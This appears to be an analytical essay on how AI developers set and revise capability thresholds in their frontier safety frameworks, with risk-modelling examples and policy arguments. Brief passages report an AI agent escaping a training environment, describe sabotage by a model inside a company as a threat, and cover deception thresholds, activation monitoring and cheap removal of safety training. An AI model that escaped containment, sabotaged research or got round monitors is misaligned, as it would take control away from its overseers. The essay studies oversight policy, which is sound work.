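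Wei and colleagues had already warned that giving credit only for an exact answer "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". But they thought this explained only part of what they saw, because some of the sudden gains were on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right.

Schaeffer and colleagues addressed that objection in 2023. They took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly and rescored the answers with the Brier score, which measures how much probability a model puts on the right option, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric. However, the tipping point that Du and colleagues found the next year still appeared when they used the Brier score.

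Work published in 2025 supported both sides. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then rose sharply. But a trend line fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones did on every intermediate step. It failed only at the last step, which was simple division, most likely because errors had built up along the way, as in the ten-step example.

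*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that models' results on an addition task formed clusters of success and failure that a change of metric could not remove. This supports the view that some jumps in capability are not just a product of the metric. But the share of models that learned the skill rose gradually with model size. A single series of models could therefore show a sudden breakthrough or a smooth trend, depending on luck.

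In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind sudden gains in capability. They followed language models of five sizes through training, with ten runs of each size. On a task that involved repeating a sequence, a model's probability of giving the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply as the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the rise, that version could also do much of the task. Larger models showed the sharp rise earlier on average, and more reliably.

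In these small models, real jumps in individual runs add up to a smooth average, just as individual attackers do. But developers train very few frontier models, so one of them could gain a particular skill suddenly even if the average over many hypothetical runs would have risen smoothly. A broad ability such as breaking into networks probably consists of many skills that a model learns at different times, which would make the overall rise smoother, but nobody has shown this for dangerous abilities.

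Researchers still disagree about how predictable such gains are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It also describes how models' ability to add large numbers leapt, without any increase in model size, once people prompted them to work step by step. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

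### When all-or-nothing scoring is right

A jump in capability that comes from the metric can still reflect a real jump in harm. If a thief has to open ten locks to reach a vault, opening nine gets the thief nothing. A test that gives credit only for opening all ten would exaggerate how suddenly the thief's skill improved, but it would accurately track the bank's losses.

Other harms are more gradual. Each convincing scam email may bring in another victim, so a count of partial successes is a better guide. Many attacks fall in between. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but increasingly it only steals them, so an attack that fails at encryption can still make money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* mentions this case but counts an attack as successful only if every step succeeds, and it acknowledges that this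 ignores partial success.

Scores on single steps give earlier warning than scores on complete attacks, though complete attacks show more directly what an attacker could achieve. On AISI's 32-step simulated network, for example, a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps would still complete only about 3 per cent of attacks, so an evaluator who measured only complete attacks would have little warning.

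Anterola and colleagues nevertheless interpret the first complete attacks on that network, in April 2026, as a real jump in capability. The evidence for a jump is weaker than this suggests, because earlier models with no successes may still have had some chance of completing an attack. A model that completes one attack in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Anterola and colleagues propose starting stronger safeguards when the lower confidence limit on a model's completion rate is above zero, so that the decision does not depend on one lucky attempt. But their method puts this limit above zero after any success, so one lucky attempt would still trigger the safeguards.

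### Estimating risk from test scores

A few groups have tried to quantify every step from test scores to harm. The most detailed attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. It models each kind with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for one quantity depend on the values of the quantities that feed into it.

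The inputs are the hardest tasks an AI system can solve on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. These inputs affect the estimates of how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. The result is a range of possible yearly losses.

The links between test scores and these estimates come from expert judgment. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity specialists gave a best guess for each quantity, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. Because this took so much work, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts to cover all nine kinds of attack.

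Estimated losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI for seven of the nine kinds of attack, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task on both benchmarks. The increase across the nine came partly from more attacks, partly from better ones and partly from greater damage, and no single factor explained most of it.

The estimated losses from state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies fell. The simulated experts' estimates reflected the possibility that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. But the fall is partly an artefact of the method, because their ranges were narrower than those for a world without AI and left out some of the rare, very costly outcomes that raise an average.

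The human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their estimates included such extreme possibilities that the average was above the middle half of outcomes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that baseline. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

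These numbers also can't show whether risk jumps. The experts considered only five levels of difficulty on each benchmark, so a sharp rise between two levels could mean that the tasks were far apart in difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable system, which makes their curve jagged for no good reason. They often explained that the danger would increase greatly once AI got past a narrow bottleneck, such as writing sophisticated exploits for attacks on large infrastructure. That matches the single-obstacle case, but it is a language model's opinion about attacks that have not happened.

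Jackson and colleagues also recommend Bayesian networks, partly because developers could update them as evidence comes in. Suppose experts think that 20 per cent of phishing attacks of a certain kind will succeed, and the researchers give that opinion the weight of ten observed cases. If 15 of the next 30 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes $(2 + 15)/(10 + 30)$, or about 43 per cent. Jackson and colleagues would replace yes-or-no cut-offs with such probabilities. They illustrate the approach with phishing but do not produce a finished estimate.

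Anterola and colleagues calculate that the yearly harm from cybercrime would rise by about $68 billion if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and left out any benefit to defenders. Their firmest claim is that the extra harm would exceed $1 billion a year across the whole interval.

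About $50 billion of that $68 billion comes from low-skilled, high-volume crime such as phishing and common malware. If this is roughly right, the abrupt improvement in complete network attacks in April 2026 affected only the smaller part of the total, and most of the extra harm would come from crimes that AI can gradually make more common. However, Anterola and colleagues say that low-skilled crime dominates because of how they built the model, so this is not an independent finding.

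By their method, to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public release would give them. Over a short period, deciding who may use a model could therefore change expected harm more than a new generation of models does.

Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number for biology. Researchers in cyber can compare their estimates with reports of real break-ins, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how much damage they do. Researchers have to rely on expert judgment, which can be badly wrong even about AI's abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 experts expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but that later tests showed it already had. Unlike that forecast, an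 estimate of how much harm would follow if the last obstacle to a biological attack disappeared cannot be checked by a test.

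## How the thresholds changed once models came close

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their first thresholds when models were well short of them, and all three have since revised them. Their reasons for the revisions are evidence about where the thresholds came from. If a threshold marked a real jump in risk, better measurement should move it only slightly, much as better thermometers refined the measured boiling point of water. If people simply chose the threshold, they may also split it, merge it with another or drop it because nothing depended on it.

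### Anthropic gives up pre-set levels

Anthropic keeps a changelog of its policy, usually with a reason for each revision. These are the main changes to its thresholds and to the safeguards tied to them:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Turns the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint, adds a threshold for AI research, and replaces pre-set tests with a case that the model is far enough below each threshold | Self-replication at the original level did not call for ASL-3. Pre-set tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. |
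| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and splits the AI research threshold in two | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | The few employees who could steal a model do not add much to the risk |
| February 2026 | Stops specifying safeguards for future levels, and separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry | One company cannot keep overall risk low if its competitors carry on |
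| April 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold | To reflect its intent better |
| May 2026 | Rewords the novel-weapons threshold | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| July 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold again | AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress should not count |

Self-replication here means a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Under the first policy, a model that could do this needed stronger safeguards. Since October 2024, it has needed only further tests while Anthropic speeds up its preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted "to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. The changelog cites no test result or discovery about self-replication. Anthropic thus came close to admitting that it chose the original line as a placeholder.

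Six months later, in April 2025, OpenAI made a similar change. It had treated self-replication as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. From that category, it kept thresholds only for AI self-improvement, and it moved self-replication to its research list because the threat model was not mature enough. Two companies reaching similar conclusions makes it more likely that the original threshold was a poor one, though both also benefited from having one fewer trigger.

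Anthropic's 2024 revision removed a threshold and also loosened two numerical requirements. The first policy had required a sixfold safety buffer and a new assessment after three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates, because nobody could say with confidence how wide it should be, and lengthened the interval to six months to give its staff time to improve the tests. Both explanations are reasonable, but the changes also made the policy vaguer and easier to comply with.

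The AI research threshold has had three wordings in less than five months. The July version settles a case that the earlier ones left open. Suppose AI capability used to rise by 10 points a year and would now rise by only 4 without AI tools, perhaps because people have used up the easiest ideas. With the tools, it still rises by 10. AI has made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the pace hasn't increased. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and this trend could simply continue. That fits the threat model, but it also means AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research before the pace of progress crosses the threshold. The other part of the threshold would still apply if models could replace all of the research staff at a competitive cost.

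### Google adds levels underneath

Google DeepMind published its first framework, built around CCLs, in May 2024 and a second version in February 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 that September. The new version added a CCL for harmful manipulation, based on Google's research into how AI models manipulate people. It also extended safety case reviews, which Google had previously done only before external launches, to large internal deployments of models that reach the CCLs for AI research. Flynn and colleagues attributed the revision to lessons from earlier versions and new practices elsewhere in the field.

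Version 3.0 also narrowed the CCL definitions to the threats that most needed strict controls. Seven months later, version 3.1 added TCLs below them, which Google said would help it to spot "less extreme risks sooner". Google may have needed the TCLs to fill a gap left by the narrower CCLs, but neither change depended on finding a point where risk jumps.

The treatment of deception is a clearer sign that Google chose where to set its thresholds. Version 2.0 had exploratory CCLs for "instrumental reasoning", meant to warn Google when a model started to think deceptively. The nearest equivalent in version 3.1 is the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Within 14 months, Google had moved a closely related danger from the tier for severe harm to the lower tier for significant harm, though the two abilities are not identical, so this may not be a simple demotion. An outside review, *Google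 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the earlier warning but said Google could do more to justify the levels it had chosen.

### OpenAI goes from four levels to two

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" in the April 2025 revision, explaining that they had played no part in how it carried out the work. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it presented the remaining two as a way to tie each level to specific commitments. Tying levels to commitments is a sensible way to design a rule, but it has little to do with where risk jumps.

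OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, while Astra's status was still uncertain, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and said that rapid progress in its own research made the work more urgent. Much of its concern was about what models might do during training and testing, before any customer could use them.

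The safeguards OpenAI described that day use a different threshold from the framework's, based on the capability of a particular model rather than on a new kind of threat. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was High for cyber, not Critical. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

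OpenAI has continued to build on the old framework. In May, a separate document on legal compliance (OpenAI, 2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. On 17 November, OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Critical for cyber. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organized safeguards by stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. If the next framework follows that plan, capability thresholds may matter less than where and how OpenAI uses a model.

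The three records mostly show companies choosing where to set thresholds. They added, merged and removed levels based on how threats might work, how easily staff could test for them and what one company could manage. Anthropic never cites a jump in test results as a reason in its changelog. Changelogs are short, so a jump could have influenced a decision without appearing in one. But a natural boundary in test results would have been a strong justification for a threshold, so a developer would have had good reason to mention it.

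### Clauses about rival models

The consequences of reaching a threshold can change even if its wording stays the same, because developers also consider what rival models can do. They look at marginal risk, which is the risk one more model adds when the others are already available. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one company's model burden its users and may prevent very little harm.

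Anthropic's first policy allowed it to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version widened this exception, and Anthropic could from then on lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, it promised to press the US government to act. Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic starts from weaker future safeguards and promises more only in certain circumstances, whereas it previously started from strong ones that it could reduce if competitors did not match them.

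Anthropic makes two conditional promises about delaying models that cross its AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, and commercial pressure would be greatest in a close race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to one.

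If Anthropic judges that risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because competitors pose the same danger, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

OpenAI lets itself relax safeguards only under the conditions described earlier, which include a public announcement. But its Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much that baseline affected the result. A rival's poorly safeguarded model could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally relaxing a requirement.

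A hypothetical example shows how far such a clause can move a threshold. A developer's policy requires strict safeguards for every model that scores 100 or above on a capability scale, but the clause permits light safeguards if the release would add fewer than five successful attacks a year. Attackers use the most capable lightly protected model they can find. A model at 90 gives them 10 successes a year, and each further point adds one.

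| Best lightly protected rival | Successful attacks a year before release | Strict safeguards apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 103 | 23 | 108 |
| 115 | 35 | 120 |

When the best such rival is at 90, a new model at 104 would add 14 attacks, so it needs strict safeguards. Once a rival releases a model at 103, the same model adds only one attack and can be released with light safeguards. The threshold in the policy is still 100, and the developer can truthfully report that its model has crossed it. In practice, strict safeguards now apply from 108, and another release by the rival raises that level to 120.

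Two developers with this clause could also raise the risk step by step. If they take turns releasing lightly protected models, each 4 points better than the last, five releases add 20 successful attacks a year, although each adds only four. OpenAI's version limits this by requiring OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival whose release justified the change, and two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. A single rival with almost no safeguards could still allow OpenAI to lower its requirement a long way, unless OpenAI decided that the change would meaningfully raise overall risk.

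### Learning or retreat

The timing of several revisions looks bad for Anthropic, and a critic can fairly say that it changed its standards and thresholds when models reached them. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect. It expressed doubt about ruling out its lower AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6, then abolished that threshold the same month. It reworded the novel-weapons threshold shortly before it struggled to judge whether Mythos 5 had reached that threshold.

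Developers who were honestly learning would revise their thresholds at about the same time, though, because few people notice that a definition is vague while every model is far below it. A better test than timing is whether the new rule lets through a model that the old one would have stopped, and whether the stated reason justifies that.

Anthropic justified the change to ASL-3 security by arguing that the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a widely shared trick for defeating those safeguards is a likelier cause than theft. That seems right about most attackers, but it is less convincing about an employee who steals the weights and publishes them, since one theft would then give everyone an unguarded model. Google drew a different conclusion when it revised its own security standard in April 2026. According to *Google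 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard for misuse CCLs adds dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and tests that simulate well-resourced attackers. The two standards differ in other ways, so Google's may not be stricter overall, but its choice suggests that the evidence left room for a different decision from Anthropic's.

A model reached the lower research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that the rewrite kept only the higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration. A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior one would no longer cross a research threshold.

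In Anthropic's defence, the old threshold was partly a proxy for the risk of sabotage. In May 2025 the company explained that the main threat at that level was a model sabotaging its work from inside the company. The 2026 policy has a threshold for that danger, based on what access a model has, which matters more for sabotage than whether it could do a junior job. Anthropic seems to have learned about the threat, but the obligation still became weaker. At the new threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models, its monitoring and the level of risk in its reports. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument against sabotage and expects to do so itself, but does not guarantee it.

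GovAI reports that Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied promises to pause its biggest change. Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. So the two readings partly agree about the cause, but differ over whether giving way to competition makes the world safer or merely suits the company.

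Anthropic could also have weakened its commitments less conspicuously, by defining the safeguards for its later levels so that they were easy to meet and then claiming to have kept every promise. It said it rejected this option because it would defeat the purpose of the policy. That is good evidence against the most cynical reading, as is the fact that the rewrite left the existing ASL-3 protections in place and weakened only what Anthropic had promised for more capable models.

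GovAI's analysts disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They preferred that it admit this openly rather than make a promise it would break, or would escape by arguing that its model added little risk. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. METR has since used one of those reports to dispute Anthropic's judgement about its AI research threshold.

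Even so, GovAI thought that Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither promise would require competitors to cooperate, which is the best argument that the rewrite gave up more than the collective problem required. GovAI also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow conditions.

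OpenAI's critics have focused on what its framework leaves out. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded important risks and that its list of changes was incomplete. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified its safeguards for Critical models. So when OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, outsiders had no earlier standard to check those safeguards against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

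OpenAI's best defence is that the threshold led it to delay training, halt work and use extra computing power. A company that only wanted to get past its own threshold could have kept saying that the evidence was unclear, as OpenAI had for more than a year in biology. The Hugging Face break-in probably accounts for some of the delay, so OpenAI might have taken many of the same steps without a threshold.

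GovAI feared that other developers would treat Anthropic's rewrite as permission to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Google's revision seven weeks later is a partial counterexample, since it raised the security standard and added earlier warnings. But Google did not adopt an equivalent of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and its new governance section does not specify who can block a release.

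## Reasons for a fixed line, and the alternatives to it

Developers have moved, merged and dropped their thresholds as models came close, so a critic could conclude that the lines were never worth drawing. The argument for that conclusion has three steps:

1. Risk rises continuously as capability rises.
2. No exact level of capability is therefore special.
3. A rule should not turn on a level that isn't special.

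If this is right, a developer has no good reason to put expensive safeguards on a model that scores 101 on some scale but not on one that scores 99.

Most test results fit the claim that risk rises continuously, although the rise could be very steep where attackers all lack the same skill. Even if the rise is smooth, a particular capability level can still matter, such as the one at which the risk begins to outweigh the cost of a safeguard. And if no level stood out, the argument against a fixed line would still depend on the claim that rules shouldn't set thresholds at unremarkable points, as many ordinary laws do.

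Laws often set fixed lines on things that change gradually. A car at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 69, but only the faster car breaks a limit of 70. Crash risk rises gradually with the alcohol in a driver's blood. Most American states set the limit at 0.08 per cent and Utah sets it at 0.05, even though alcohol affects people the same way in every state. When Japan lowered its age of majority from 20 to 18 in April 2022, about two million teenagers became legal adults at once, with no change in their maturity.

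Few people would abolish these rules, because officials would then have to judge case by case whether a driver was going dangerously fast or a 17-year-old was mature enough to sign a contract. Such judgments are slow and hard to predict, and they let officials favour people they like.

However, this comparison makes AI thresholds look more reliable than they are. Radar measures speed to within a mile or two an hour, and a birth certificate establishes someone's age. In the earlier worked example of a developer's tests, there was a 41-point gap between the scores that ruled out a model having reached the threshold and the scores that confirmed it had. Unlike motorists, AI developers also largely set their own limits and measure their own compliance. Speed limits show that a rule can reasonably draw its line at an unremarkable point, but an AI threshold will work as well as a speed limit only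 if someone trustworthy can measure the model's capabilities.

### Arbitrary points and arbitrary ranges

The critic's argument resembles the sorites paradox. One grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap, so it seems that nobody could make a heap by adding grains one at a time. Similarly, if a model at 60 needs no safeguards and one more point never makes the difference, a model at 600 needs none either. But if we start by assuming that a model at 600 needs safeguards and go down one point at a time, the same reasoning implies that even a pocket calculator needs them. Because the argument supports both conclusions, it isn't a good reason to give up thresholds.

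Philosophers disagree about where the paradox goes wrong. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that a word like "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. Supervaluationists think there are many acceptable ways to make the word exact, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. On their view, a million grains definitely make a heap, but for some smaller numbers it is neither true nor false that the grains make a heap. This view suits capability thresholds well. It can be true that a sensible line lies somewhere between 90 and 120 without it being true that the line lies at 104. Evidence and values narrow the line to a range, and then someone has to pick a point within it.

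Choosing an exact threshold arbitrarily does no harm if there are good reasons for the range it falls in. People can argue about whether the speed limit outside a school should be 20 or 25 miles an hour, but 90 would be a serious mistake. Karnofsky's tripwire for biological weapons uses a 10 per cent chance of success, and 9 per cent would have served as well. Someone who proposed 0.1 or 60 per cent would be disagreeing about how much danger to accept. By this standard, many published thresholds are too loose, because words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" don't specify even a range.

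Legal scholars draw a related distinction between rules, which fix in advance what counts as a violation, and standards, which leave that judgment until afterwards. "No faster than 70" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules take more work to write, because someone has to decide their content beforehand, but less work to apply. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

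On this account, frontier AI looks poorly suited to rules, because each developer makes only a handful of decisions about new frontier models each year and the models keep changing. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" of all the evidence is a standard, which is a sensible choice on grounds of cost. But OpenAI, unlike a court, applies the standard to its own product, often with a launch waiting, and a precise rule would leave it less room to interpret the evidence wishfully.

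### A sharp response to a gradual rise

Suppose a safeguard costs 10 units for each generation of models and removes 80 per cent of the expected harm. Without it, the expected harm from five successive generations would be 5, 8, 12, 18 and 27 units.

| Generation | Harm without the safeguard | Harm it removes | Net gain at a cost of 10 | Net gain at a cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
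| 2 | 8 | 6.4 | −3.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 9.6 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| 4 | 18 | 14.4 | +4.4 | +8.4 |
| 5 | 27 | 21.6 | +11.6 | +15.6 |

The safeguard is worth using from the fourth generation if it costs 10, and from the second if it costs 6. It breaks even when expected harm equals its cost divided by 0.8, which is 12.5 in the first case and 7.5 in the second. At a cost of 10, the developer therefore has a good reason to switch from no safeguard to a full one when a model's expected harm passes 12.5, even though nothing unusual happens to the model at that point.

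The line depends on the safeguard as well as the model, so it should move down when engineers make the safeguard less burdensome. Different safeguards also need different lines. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests imposes little burden and makes sense early, while halting development imposes a large one and needs a much higher risk to justify it. A framework that attaches several safeguards to one threshold is bound to introduce some too early or too late.

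Placing the line slightly wrong reduces the gain only a little in this example. At a cost of 10, a developer that starts with the fourth generation gains 16.0 units over all five. Starting one generation early gains 15.6, and starting one late gains 11.6. Because harm grows faster in the later generations, a developer that is unsure should start early.

The example assumes that the safeguard is either fully present or absent. That is realistic for some decisions, since a developer can't publish half of a model's weights. Monitoring, by contrast, comes in degrees. Suppose a fraction $s$ of full monitoring removes a fraction $0.8s$ of the harm $H$ and costs $10s^2$, because the last checks are the most expensive. The net gain is

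$$0.8sH - 10s^2,$$

which is largest when $s = 0.04H$, up to a maximum of 1. The best levels of monitoring for the five generations are then 20, 32, 48, 72 and 100 per cent, with a total gain of about 20.5. A single switch to full monitoring at the fourth generation still gains 16.0. But half-strength monitoring for the second, third and fourth generations, followed by full monitoring for the fifth, gains 19.3. One intermediate level, like Google's TCLs, can therefore capture most of the advantage of a smooth scale while remaining a simple rule.

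### Commitment, coordination and checking

A fixed line has advantages that the cost calculation leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. That judgment is easier to make honestly before anyone knows whose model it will delay. The developer can still change the line later, but people will notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that when a company states explicitly how much risk it will accept, any later weakening of that limit is visible.

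Lines can also help competitors act together. Two developers might each be willing to slow down if the other did, but they need to agree on when. An arbitrary point can work, just as drivers benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road, whichever side it is. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A shared line would have spread that burden among competitors. The present thresholds can't coordinate developers well, because the companies define the attacker, the task and the baseline differently.

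Of the advantages of a fixed line, current frameworks deliver checkability least. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But people outside the company often have little more than the document to judge it by.

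Some of this vagueness is avoidable. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give the example of Magic, an AI developer whose cyber threshold covers models that make it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. The tenfold figure is a choice, and the cost is hard to measure, but people who disagree about whether a model qualifies at least know what to estimate.

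### Complacency, cliffs and weak tests

A line can make the models below it seem safer than they are. In the safeguard example, with the line in the best place, the three generations below it cause 25 units of expected harm, while the two above it cause 9 because they have safeguards. An unprotected third-generation model causes more than twice as much harm as a protected fifth-generation one. Being below the threshold therefore means only that the safeguard isn't worth its cost. A developer that wants to avoid misleading people should publish an estimate of the remaining risk.

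A fixed line also rewards developers for lowering results that fall just above it. A developer whose model scores 101 against a threshold of 100 can save the whole cost of the safeguards by lowering the result two points. Intermediate levels reduce this reward. In the monitoring example, half strength costs 2.5 units and full strength costs 10, so avoiding one step saves at most 7.5 units instead of 10.

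A fixed line also gives developers a reason to test their models less thoroughly. This can happen without fraud, if a tired team stops looking for better prompts while the score is still below the line. It can also be deliberate, as when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them.

Requiring developers to show that a model is below a threshold removes part of this incentive. Imprecise tests make that harder to show, so a developer that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to make its tests more precise. The requirement doesn't help if the tests consistently understate what the model can do. Outside testers with full access to the model and their own budget are the better remedy for that.

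### What each alternative needs someone to measure

Replacing a single capability threshold changes what people have to measure, but they still have to choose a line somewhere:

| Approach | What someone has to measure | What people still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Whether the model has a stated ability | The ability, and how reliably the model must show it |
| Graduated levels | Where the model falls on a scale, and what each step of safeguards achieves | The boundaries between levels |
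| Numerical risk limit | Attempts, success rates and damage, with and without the model | How much risk to accept |
| Safety case | Evidence for each premise of the argument | How convincing the argument must be |

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers of access to AI models. Anyone could use and download models designed for learning. More capable models for research would require registration and monitoring, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, whose weights would stay private. An independent body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, area of use and safety record, and place it in the highest tier that any of these warranted. A system not yet shown to be safe might go one tier higher until its developer supplied the evidence.

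This scheme needs more measurement than a single threshold does, and people can still dispute its two boundaries. It can adjust access to a hosted model by degrees, but it has to treat the release of weights as a yes-or-no decision. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model for less than $200 of computing, so publishing the weights of a model with safeguards can amount to publishing a model without safeguards.

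A numerical risk limit states how much harm is acceptable. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a limit under which a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They consider such a limit more principled than a capability threshold but harder to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

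A numerical limit on risk is useful only if the risk can be estimated well enough to compare with it, as it can in aviation. Regulators expect airliner systems to be designed so that a catastrophic failure happens less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate the rate from tests and service records of the parts. AI developers have no comparable record for biological attacks. If experts think a model adds somewhere between 0.2 and 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, developers can't use a limit of one point to decide whether to release it.

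A limit can also require a safeguard that a cost-benefit calculation would reject. If regulators capped expected harm at 10 units in the safeguard example, the third generation would need the safeguard, because its expected harm would otherwise be 12 units. The safeguard would cost 10 units and prevent only 9.6 units of harm. Requiring it may still be right, because the developer pays for the safeguard, while the harm falls on strangers who never agreed to the trade.

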